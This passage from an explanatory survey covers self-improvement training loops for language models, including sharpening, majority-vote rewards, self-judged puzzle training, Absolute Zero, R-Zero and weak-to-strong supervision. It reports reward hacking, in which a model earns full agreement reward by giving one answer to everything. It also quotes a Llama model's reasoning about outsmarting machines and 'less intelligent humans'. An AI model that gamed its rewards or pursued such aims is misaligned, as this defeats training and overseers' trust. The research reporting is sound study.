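and prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows in proportion to C. They found one way around this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can need far fewer samples, provided that the possible models have a helpful mathematical structure.

Once the best response has a probability above 50%, choosing the most likely token at each step is certain to produce it. The model then produces in one attempt a response that previously took many attempts to find.

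The most likely response can still be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' tests with seven models and six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 responses often beat picking the most likely token at each step. On competition mathematics, one small model tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models on the selected responses, and these models kept a significant part of the benefit.

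In this theory, the original model fixes the target in advance, so even unlimited rounds of self-judgement can only bring the model closer to a response it already rated highest. This could still look like a new ability if, for example, sharpening made the model routinely write the 200-token solution described earlier, which the original model writes once in 28,500 attempts. But the loop would have to find that solution first, which would take tens of thousands of attempts at that one problem. And if the response the model rates highest is wrong, perfect sharpening makes it give that response every time.

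### When the majority decides

For questions with a short final answer, a developer can replace the self-reward with a vote. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training makes the attempts that reached it more likely. As with the chess players' moves, whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 40% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. In a vote among 64 attempts, the right answer wins about 99% of the time. On question B, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and assorted other answers the other 20%. Here the most common wrong answer nearly always wins the vote. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer.

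| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, right answer | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| Question B, right answer | 30% | 20% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Question B, popular wrong answer | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

The developer has no answer key and sees only how often the attempts agree with the majority. That figure rises from 40% to 91% on question A and from 50% to 94% on question B, so the two look like equal successes. But on question B, the chance that ten attempts include the right answer falls from 97% at the start to 30% after four rounds. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in pass@k.

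Average accuracy can still rise a long way. If 80% of the questions are like A and 20% are like B, it rises from 38% to 74% in four rounds and then approaches 80%, the share of questions on which the original model's majority answer was right. In this calculation, the loop trains the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting, after which further rounds bring no improvement. A real model might do better or worse, because training on one question can change its answers to others.

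Rewarding agreement can also fail more completely, because the reward depends only on whether the model's answers match, not on the question. If the model learns to answer "1" to everything, its attempts always agree and it earns the full reward on every question, including those it used to get right. Under group relative policy optimization, all the advantages would then be zero, so further training would not correct the problem.

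Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that rewards based on majority votes or low uncertainty have shown early promise but lead to reward hacking and collapse in long training runs. The early gains in the R-Zero experiment also reversed, but the questions in R-Zero were also model-generated, so the voting may not be the only cause.

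### Self-judgement on logic puzzles

An experiment on self-judgement is most informative if the researchers have the true answers and withhold them from the model. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) does this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which. If Ann says "Ben and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, because a knight wouldn't call herself a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Ben must be a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

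The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. It accepted a solution if at least 60% of the verdicts were "correct" and rejected it if at least 60% were "incorrect". The researchers discarded solutions that met neither threshold. Training then made the accepted solutions more likely relative to the rejected ones. In a second version, the model criticized and revised its solution over several turns, and the researchers trained it on pairs in which the judge rejected one attempt and accepted the next. For comparison, they also trained each model on solutions sorted using the true answers. The table gives percent accuracy on all the test puzzles after one round.

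| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Self-judged | Self-judged with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

Self-judgement began to help at 4 billion parameters. The 1B model got worse at this threshold, and the best of four thresholds raised its score only to 8.4%. With revision, the 12B model did almost as well as it did with true answers.

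The models' accuracy as judges helps explain the difference. The researchers gave each of the two smaller models 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. The 1B model accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, which is hardly better than chance. The 4B model was also a weak judge at first, accepting 26 right and 21 wrong, but after one round of training it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong, so learning to solve the puzzles had also made it a better judge. Revision was similarly unreliable. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones. For the 1B model, the two numbers were nearly equal.

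Across model families, however, size does not reliably predict how much a model gains from judging itself. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights improved only from 17.3% to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% when it trained with true answers. The wording of the judge's prompt can also matter a great deal. In a test on 60 puzzles, Gemma 27B's accuracy as a judge ranged from 70% to 92% across four wordings, and choosing the best one requires true answers to check against.

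Qi and colleagues also tested whether a model could progress from easy puzzles to hard ones, as GPT-J had progressed to longer and longer sums with an outside check. The results for the 4B model are as follows.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| One self-judged round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 |
| Three self-judged rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 |
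| Self-judged on 2–3 people, then on 4–5 | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| One round with true answers | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 |
| One self-judged round, then one with true answers | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 |

Without any true answers, the model roughly doubled its score on the hardest puzzles, so some of what it learned carried over. But it stalled at about 20%, even when it moved on to puzzles of intermediate difficulty, while one more round with true answers took it to 30%. The researchers conclude that self-judgement doesn't reliably teach a model to solve much harder problems. The 12B model is a partial exception. Its score on the hardest puzzles rose from 24.4% to 27.5% with revision and 27.0% with true answers, so neither method helped much.

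Most of the improvement looks like sharpening. Over three self-judged rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. Unlike in the GSM8K experiment, this share did not fall, at least up to 32 attempts.

The gains were small on more varied problems. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 examples from a collection that includes proofs and science questions, which no program can easily check. Its score on competition mathematics problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its GSM8K score stayed at 89%. Doubling the examples did not help consistently and slightly lowered the scores on two of the tests. The researchers suspect that the judge cannot tell plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning on open-ended problems. They could not test this, because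 those problems have no answer key.

### Training on unchecked code

One recent result seems to show that a model can improve without any judging. Zhang, Bai and their colleagues at Apple had language models write a single solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They ran no tests and removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. They then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions, right or wrong. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's single-attempt score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On the hard problems, its chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. All six models improved, by between 2 and 13 points on a single attempt.

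Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, as when the program has to compare a variable with one specific value. At a "fork", several continuations are reasonable, such as starting with a loop or a recursive function. A low temperature helps the model avoid mistakes at locks but makes it try the same approach every time, and raising the temperature to get more variety at forks causes more mistakes at locks.

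Suppose that at each lock the right token has a probability of 90%, and 100 wrong tokens share the other 10%. A program with 50 locks then has a 0.5% chance of getting them all right. Now suppose the model writes its training examples using only the three most likely tokens at each position. The right token's probability at a lock rises to 99.8%, and the chance of getting all 50 right rises to 89%. At a fork with three good options, this restriction changes nothing. Training on these examples also makes it practical to sample from the model at a higher temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, the right token at a lock would have a probability of 48% in the old model and 98% in the new one, while the three options at the fork would become closer to equally likely.

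The researchers tested this account by removing the cut-off and raising the temperature to 2 when generating the training examples. About 62% of the outputs then contained no usable code, and many turned into a jumble of languages. Training on them still raised the model's score to 48.1%, so correct programs can't be the main source of the gain. In this case, the gain depended on applying a cut-off when the trained model wrote its answers.

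In the idealised example, a developer could get the same benefit by applying the cut-off to the old model without training it. Zhang and colleagues report that real models don't behave this way. When they changed the temperature of the original 30B model, its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. However, they seem to have varied mainly the temperature and kept to the recommended cut-offs, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better cut-off alone could achieve.

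The method selects individual tokens rather than whole programs, using the model's own probabilities. It is therefore related to sharpening, and the researchers describe the result as unlocking capability that the models already had. Unlike ordinary sharpening, it preserves variety, since for most of the models the rate of at least one success in five attempts rose by more than the rate of success in a single attempt.

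This helps explain why the programming models did better than the OLMo-2 models, which got slightly worse after training on their own unselected text. The OLMo-2 models wrote general text with no task to solve, and were tested on knowledge and reading as well as reasoning. The programming models had already learned to follow instructions, and they practised the kind of problem they were tested on. Code is also unusually sensitive to small errors, so removing unlikely tokens helps a lot, whereas in an encyclopedia article it might remove a rare name or date. Each programming model also trained only once on its own outputs, and a second round would have fewer unlikely tokens left to remove.

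The result may not hold far beyond these conditions. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), which cites the Apple study as the closest earlier work, reports that training a model on its own unfiltered outputs can make it worse, but that filtering them by strong self-verification improved performance in several fields.

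## Letting the model set its own tasks

In nearly all the loops so far, people supplied the problems or the program that generated them. Any fixed set of problems eventually stops being useful, because a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. One way to keep a loop going is to have the model produce new problems at the right level. The clearest successes are programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Every game brings up new positions, and the opponent gets stronger as the player does.

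### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its developers had first trained it on thousands of games played by people. A year later, DeepMind (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

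Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, has a neural network that takes a board position and produces both a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

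Before each move, the program also runs a tree search. It follows many possible continuations of the game, preferring moves to which the network gives a high probability, that led to good positions earlier in the search, and that it has not yet tried often. It then turns the number of times it chose each first move into a new set of probabilities. These are usually better than the network's own, because the search evaluates positions several moves later, where the outcome is often clearer.

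Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search follows 100 continuations. Because the first move turns out to lose a piece, only 20 of them begin with that move, while 70 begin with the second and 10 with the third. The program will probably play the second move, and training will shift the network's probabilities towards 20%, 70% and 10%.

At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

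(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²,

where v is the result the network predicted, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is the same kind of loss as in pre-training, with the search's choices in place of human text. In the example, it falls from 1.14 to 0.80 as the network comes to match the search. The last term keeps the weights small.

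The improved network then guides AlphaZero's next search, which can find even better moves. This is the main difference from the chess network that learned from Stockfish's stored computation, because Stockfish did not improve as that network learned.

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the leading shogi program Elmo after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, so four hours of training used about 20,000 chip-hours of play. After the full training run, AlphaZero played 100 games against a strong program in each of chess, shogi and Go.

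| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came from better judgement about which moves to examine.

The method works for more games than any single network it produces. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

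### What games have and most language tasks lack

Self-play in board games depends on exact rules. A computer can continue any game to its end without making an illegal move, so it can generate as many practice games as its computing power allows. Programming and formal proof are similar because a computer can run any program or check any proof that a model writes. But a computer cannot simulate a negotiation this exactly. A language model can play the other negotiator, but a strategy that works on the model may not work on a person.

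The rules also determine who wins. Only one copy can win, so the two can't both succeed by playing badly, whereas attempts rewarded for agreement can all succeed with the same wrong answer. A two-player game has a winner even when both sides play at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games, but random tokens almost never form a working program or a correct proof.

The search must also choose better moves than the network does alone, or the network would learn nothing from it. The closest equivalent for a language model is to write many attempts and choose among them, but choosing by vote can give a worse result than a single attempt. Searching token by token is harder than searching chess moves because a chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

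Finally, the opponent in self-play is always at about the player's own level, and an even match is the most informative kind because its result is the hardest to predict. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the best player so far generated the games until a new version beat it at least 55% of the time and replaced it. AlphaZero always used its latest network. A mathematics problem, however, doesn't get harder as the model improves, so someone has to replace it once the model can solve it.

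Because of these differences, some sceptics argue that there can be no "ChatGPT-Zero", a language model that teaches itself as AlphaGo Zero did. They say that training on a model's own best outputs stops helping after two or three rounds, because the model soon produces only outputs that it rates as equally good. In a game, the search keeps finding new positions to learn from, but a language model has no comparable way to select useful new data. The sceptics treat theorem proving as a partial exception.

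The evidence supports them on loops that rely on self-judgement. In the Qwen-1.5 models, the generation–verification gap almost vanished within two or three rounds. Progress can last much longer with an outside check, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had one, improved over thousands of training steps. But R1-Zero practised on problems that people had collected, so its success doesn't show that a model can find useful new problems for itself.

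### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own programming exercises. A Python interpreter, which runs Python programs, checked both the exercises and the answers.

Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that adds up the digits of a number turns the input 347 into the output 14. In one kind of exercise, the model predicts the output from the program and the input. In another, it sees the program and an output, and finds an input that produces that output. Any suitable input is correct, so 59 would do as well as 347. In a third kind, the model sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter then tests this program on further examples.

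The interpreter works out the answer to each exercise, so the model can set exercises that it can't yet solve reliably. The interpreter accepts an exercise if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice.

The same model both proposes and solves the exercises. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

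0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The proposer also gets a penalty for invalid exercises.

Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward as favouring moderate difficulty. Yet according to the formula, an exercise that the solver gets right 10% of the time earns 0.9, while one it gets right half the time earns only 0.5. The limited number of attempts makes up for this to some extent, because very hard exercises usually go unsolved and earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes ten attempts, the expected reward is

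(1 − p) − (1 − p)^10,

which is highest when p is about 23%. With more attempts, the best strategy for the proposer would be to set even harder exercises.

The researchers tested the models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which they had used for training. The table shows the average percentage scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
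|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Mathematics scores improved more than programming scores, although the models had practised only on programs. The 7B Coder model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points more than the best earlier model of its size in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 problems from a human-made collection.

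These gains may overstate what the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the plain 7B model that its developers trained to follow instructions, scored 46.7 on the same tests without self-play. The plain model scored almost the same after self-play, so part of its gain may have come from learning to answer questions properly. Also, two of the six mathematics sets have only 30 questions each, so a single answer changes the score on that set by more than three points.

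Training the model as a proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the plain 7B model only as a solver and prompted it for exercises, it scored 45.4 overall, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on exercises that an interpreter could check, and they acknowledge that training the proposer may not be the most important part of the method.

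"Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means the researchers supplied no collection of exercises or answers. They gave the model one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say it could have started without one. But the model had already learned to write Python and solve mathematics problems from a huge amount of mostly human-written text. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, but a language model that began that way could not have written a valid exercise. The larger Coder models also gained more than the smaller ones, which suggests the method depends heavily on what the model can already do.

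The researchers also report a safety concern. While reasoning about an exercise, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". The researchers conclude that such loops still need human oversight, even if people no longer have to write the exercises.

### R-Zero

Most questions in ordinary language have no interpreter to work out the answer. In R-Zero, the system that Wang and colleagues ran for 15 rounds, a vote takes its place. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share a of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

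1 − 2 · |a − 1/2|.

The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The table compares it with the proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero*, where s is the share of attempts that are actually correct.

| Share s or a | Reward in *Absolute Zero* | Reward in *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The Solver's answers may disagree because a question is hard, but also because it is ambiguous or makes no sense. In the earlier voting example, the model gave the same wrong answer to question B half the time. In R-Zero, that question would earn the Challenger the highest possible reward, and the Solver would then train on the wrong answer.

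In each round, the researchers trained the Challenger, had it write 8,000 questions, and kept those on which three to seven of the ten answers agreed. They then trained the Solver on these questions for 15 steps. The table shows the Solver's average score on seven sets of mathematics problems and, for the largest model, the percentage of voted answers that were correct according to Google's Gemini model.

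| Qwen3 model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, score | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B, score | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B, score | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| 4B, correct voted answers | – | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The smallest model peaked in that round, while the 4B model kept improving slowly until the third round and then got worse. The longer run by Wang and colleagues peaked early too. The gains extended beyond mathematics, as the 4B model's average score on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2.

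The voted answers became less accurate because the questions became harder. The Solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. In this smaller test, which used GPT-4o as the judge, the estimated accuracy of the voted answers was 79%, 69% and 63% over the three rounds. These estimates are well above those made with Gemini, and neither judge is a true answer key, but accuracy declined steadily under both. In *Absolute Zero*, a harder exercise doesn't make the interpreter less accurate. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, R-Zero's lead author acknowledged that this decline is a fundamental problem and called the work a proof of concept.

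Wrong answers are probably not the only cause of the later losses. The 0.6B model started to get worse when 71% of its voted answers were correct, but the 4B model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lose variety or reinforce their own biases, as in other cases of model collapse. When a single 4B model played both roles, its score peaked at 47.3 in the first round, and by the third round only 33% of its voted answers were correct. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

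Even a loop that stops improving after three rounds can be useful preparation for further training. A 4B model that went through R-Zero and then trained on problems with human-supplied answers scored up to 2.35 points higher than one that trained only on those problems.

### Longer sums and larger mazes

A model can train on its own answers for much longer if the tasks get harder in small enough steps. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed this with small language models of 14 million weights in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). They first trained each model on short problems with correct answers. Then, in each round, a program generated slightly longer problems, the model answered them, and the researchers trained it on those answers and all the earlier data. Unlike the proposer in *Absolute Zero*, the model did not choose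 its tasks.

| Task | Longest problem with correct answers supplied | Longest problem solved reliably after the loop | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | 120 characters | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and vote |
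| Finding a path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Vote |

Writing numbers with the last digit first makes addition easier because the model can handle carries in the order they arise. Addition in this format and the string tasks needed no filter. The model began to fail at ordinary addition after a few rounds without a filter. On multiplication, it still solved only 13.7% of 6 × 6 problems after seven rounds.

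The filters work without access to the correct answers. A model facing an unusually long problem tends to leave out digits or steps, so the length filter removes answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. For the vote, the researchers trained several models separately from different random starting points. In multiplication, they kept an answer only if at least four of five models gave it. On problems with a 5-digit and a 6-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. The models had learned the same task but made different mistakes, as the chess players in the earlier example did. In the mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked every move and the destination.

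Without an effective filter, errors build up in what Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". Mistakes on sums of one length make the model worse at the next length, where it produces more mistakes to train on. Getting from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds if each adds one digit. If accuracy fell by 1% of its previous value in each round, it would end at 43% of its starting value.

To find out how many mistakes a model could tolerate, the researchers deliberately added some to its training data. Realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit or a digit that was off by one, did more damage than random numbers. A model could tolerate more mistakes in round 20 than in round 5. It became more likely to repeat the mistakes when given the same sums, but it could still learn to solve longer sums if the mistakes were rare enough.

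After more rounds, the models could also handle sums several digits longer than any they had trained on, so the researchers could increase the length faster. With larger steps, a model reached perfect scores on 10 × 10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, the researchers chose the step size using true test scores, which a developer without an answer key would not have.

These models acquired a new ability in the sense used here. Before the loop, they could solve problems only slightly longer than those in their training data. Afterwards, they could reliably solve a whole class of much longer ones without having seen any correct answers from outside at those lengths. But the ability is narrow. A model that adds 100-digit numbers follows the same procedure as for 16 digits and has not learned any other kind of arithmetic. In the blog post *Recursive Improvement*, Kellogg similarly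 argues that the method needs some version of the skill to exist already and can then develop it to its limit.

The increases in difficulty also have to be small. When the Gemma model in the Knights and Knaves experiment moved on to larger puzzles, it solved fewer than half of them and could not reliably tell which solutions were right. In the addition experiments, the model was almost always right about sums one digit longer, so its answers were good training data for the next round. The form of the task matters too. The models could extend multiplication to longer numbers only when they wrote out the intermediate steps, because a model that gives the product directly does poorly even on slightly longer numbers.

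Lee and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define difficulty for most real tasks. Adding a digit makes a sum a little harder, but there is no such simple way to make a legal argument or a scientific question a little harder.

### Keeping self-set tasks varied and useful

A model that sets its own tasks may also keep writing the same kind of question, since a question that earned a high reward once will probably do so again. R-Zero includes a repetition penalty to prevent this. A program groups questions that share much of their wording, then lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If half the questions in a batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.5 from a maximum reward of 1.

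The 2026 conference version of *R-Zero* measures most directly how much this matters. Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model without the penalty, and then without the filter that keeps only questions with medium agreement.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| Full method | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| Without repetition penalty | 45.8 | 28.7 |
| Without filter | 47.4 | 26.7 |

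Without the penalty, the model lost about half of its gains on both kinds of test. Without the filter, it kept most of its gains in mathematics but almost none in general reasoning. The researchers suggest that the filter removes many ambiguous questions as well as those that are too easy or too hard.

The penalty compares only the wording of questions within a single batch, so the Challenger could avoid it by rephrasing the same problem or by writing the same varied set of questions in every batch. *Absolute Zero* deals with part of this problem by showing the proposer some of its earlier exercises and asking for different ones. When Zhao and colleagues replaced these examples with a fixed prompt, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, a larger drop than when they did not train the proposer.

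Huang and colleagues saw less difference when they allowed questions on any subject instead of only mathematics. The 8B model's averages in mathematics and general reasoning each rose by about half a point, and the 4B model's averages fell slightly.

Another way to get more varied tasks is to use outside material. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one model to write questions and another to answer them with the help of a search tool. As the answering model improves, simple questions earn the question-writing model less reward, which pushes it towards questions that require several searches. People write neither the questions nor the answers. But the search results can contain facts that neither model learned in pre-training, so this is not a closed loop like R-Zero.

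## Passing outputs to other models and to successors

In most of the loops described so far, the model trained on its own outputs. A developer can instead use the outputs to train a different model, which may be larger, trained on other data, or the developer's next product. If the second model is better than the first, the outputs may not be the reason, because its size or earlier training could also explain the improvement.

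### A larger student

Distillation usually produces a small student that is nearly as good as its large teacher. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, made the student larger instead. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into a thousand categories.

The first teacher was a network with 66 million weights that had learned from the human labels alone. It labelled 81 million photographs from another collection. A student with 480 million weights then trained on these photographs and the original human-labelled ones. The researchers repeated the process twice, each time using the latest student as the teacher.

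| Network and source of labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 66 million weights, people only | 85.0 |
| 480 million weights, people only | 85.5 |
| 480 million weights, people and the small network | 87.6 |
| 480 million weights, people and the previous student | 88.1 |
| The same again, with more teacher-labelled photographs per batch | 88.4 |

Of the total gain of 3.4 points, Xie and colleagues credit 0.5 to the larger network and 2.9 to the training method. This division probably understates the importance of size. When the student was no larger than the teacher, one round added only about 0.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the large student. (The large student also saw more teacher-labelled photographs per batch, so the comparison isn't exact.)

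The student could beat its teacher partly because it had a harder task. The teacher labelled clean photographs using its whole network, while the student had to reproduce those labels from distorted copies with parts of its network randomly switched off. A teacher that recognises a bicycle in a clear photograph can thus teach a student to recognise one in a poor photograph. In a test with a medium-sized network as both teacher and student, training with this "noise" raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%, while training without it raised accuracy only to 84.3%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the final student scored 83.7%, compared with 49.6% for a network of the same size that had learned from human labels alone.

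However, the teacher supplied only the labels. The 81 million photographs were original data, so the loop was not closed. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a huge supply of real questions without answers.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

A large language model starts with much more ability, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human text before training on the teacher's outputs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied what happens when such a model learns from a much weaker one. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the people.

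For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. To find out how well the large model could do, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels. They measured the share of the gap that the student closed:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

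If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy with correct labels 90%, the student has closed half the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in pre-training as the smallest. The student beat its teacher in almost every combination, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often closed more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students closed more than 40% when the teacher was nearly their size, but almost none with the smallest teachers. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually closed only about 10%.

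Nearly all of this gain came from the student's size and pre-training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Burns and colleagues explain that the teacher only needs to draw out what the student already knows, not teach it a new skill. The labels show the student which task to do. For the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that these models needed little instruction. The measure also has a built-in ceiling, since it compares the student with the same model trained on correct labels.

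A student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited examples and perfect imitation, it would copy every mistake and close none of the gap. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have closed about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

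Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for making confident predictions. If the teacher gives a film review a 60% chance of being positive and the student gives it 10%, ordinary training pulls the student towards 60%, while the extra term pushes it towards zero. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the term raised the share of the gap closed on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term is a form of self-judgement, so it helps only if the student's predictions are better than the teacher's. It made the results slightly worse when the two models were close in size.

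For chess, the researchers had the small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one, which taught the final student. That student did better than one taught directly by the small model. The same approach helped only a little on the language questions and not at all in predicting preferences. The chain resembles a series of increasingly capable generations, but the developer has to pre-train each larger model separately, and the chain ends with the largest model the developer has.

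*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports these findings with theory. For classification, it traces the main limits to the quality of the weak teacher and to the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. For predicting quantities, it proves that under certain assumptions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

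A student that agrees with its teacher about everything therefore gains nothing. Disagreement can help, for example, when the true relationship between two quantities is a straight line, the teacher's predictions wobble around it, and the student can draw only straight lines. The student can't copy the wobbles, so its best fit leaves many of them out. If errors are measured as squared distances, the two sides of the formula are exactly equal, by Pythagoras's theorem. The student improves because its form suits the problem, an advantage it had before the teacher produced anything. If the true relationship were curved, the same student might do worse than its teacher.

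### Models that learn from one another

Several models can also learn from a common pool of their outputs. This already happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet, which includes text from many models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each other's outputs?*, studied the effects over several rounds of training. In their scheme, each developer starts with shared public human data and some private human data. After every round, the models add their outputs to the pool, and each developer then trains on a mixture of these new outputs and the data it started with.

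In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.2, an open language model, with 3 billion weights each. The first copy's private data were science questions, and the second's were school mathematics problems. The table shows the loss (lower is better) on each subject at the start and after eight rounds.

| Model and subject | Start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic data | Only synthetic data |
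|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Science model on mathematics | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

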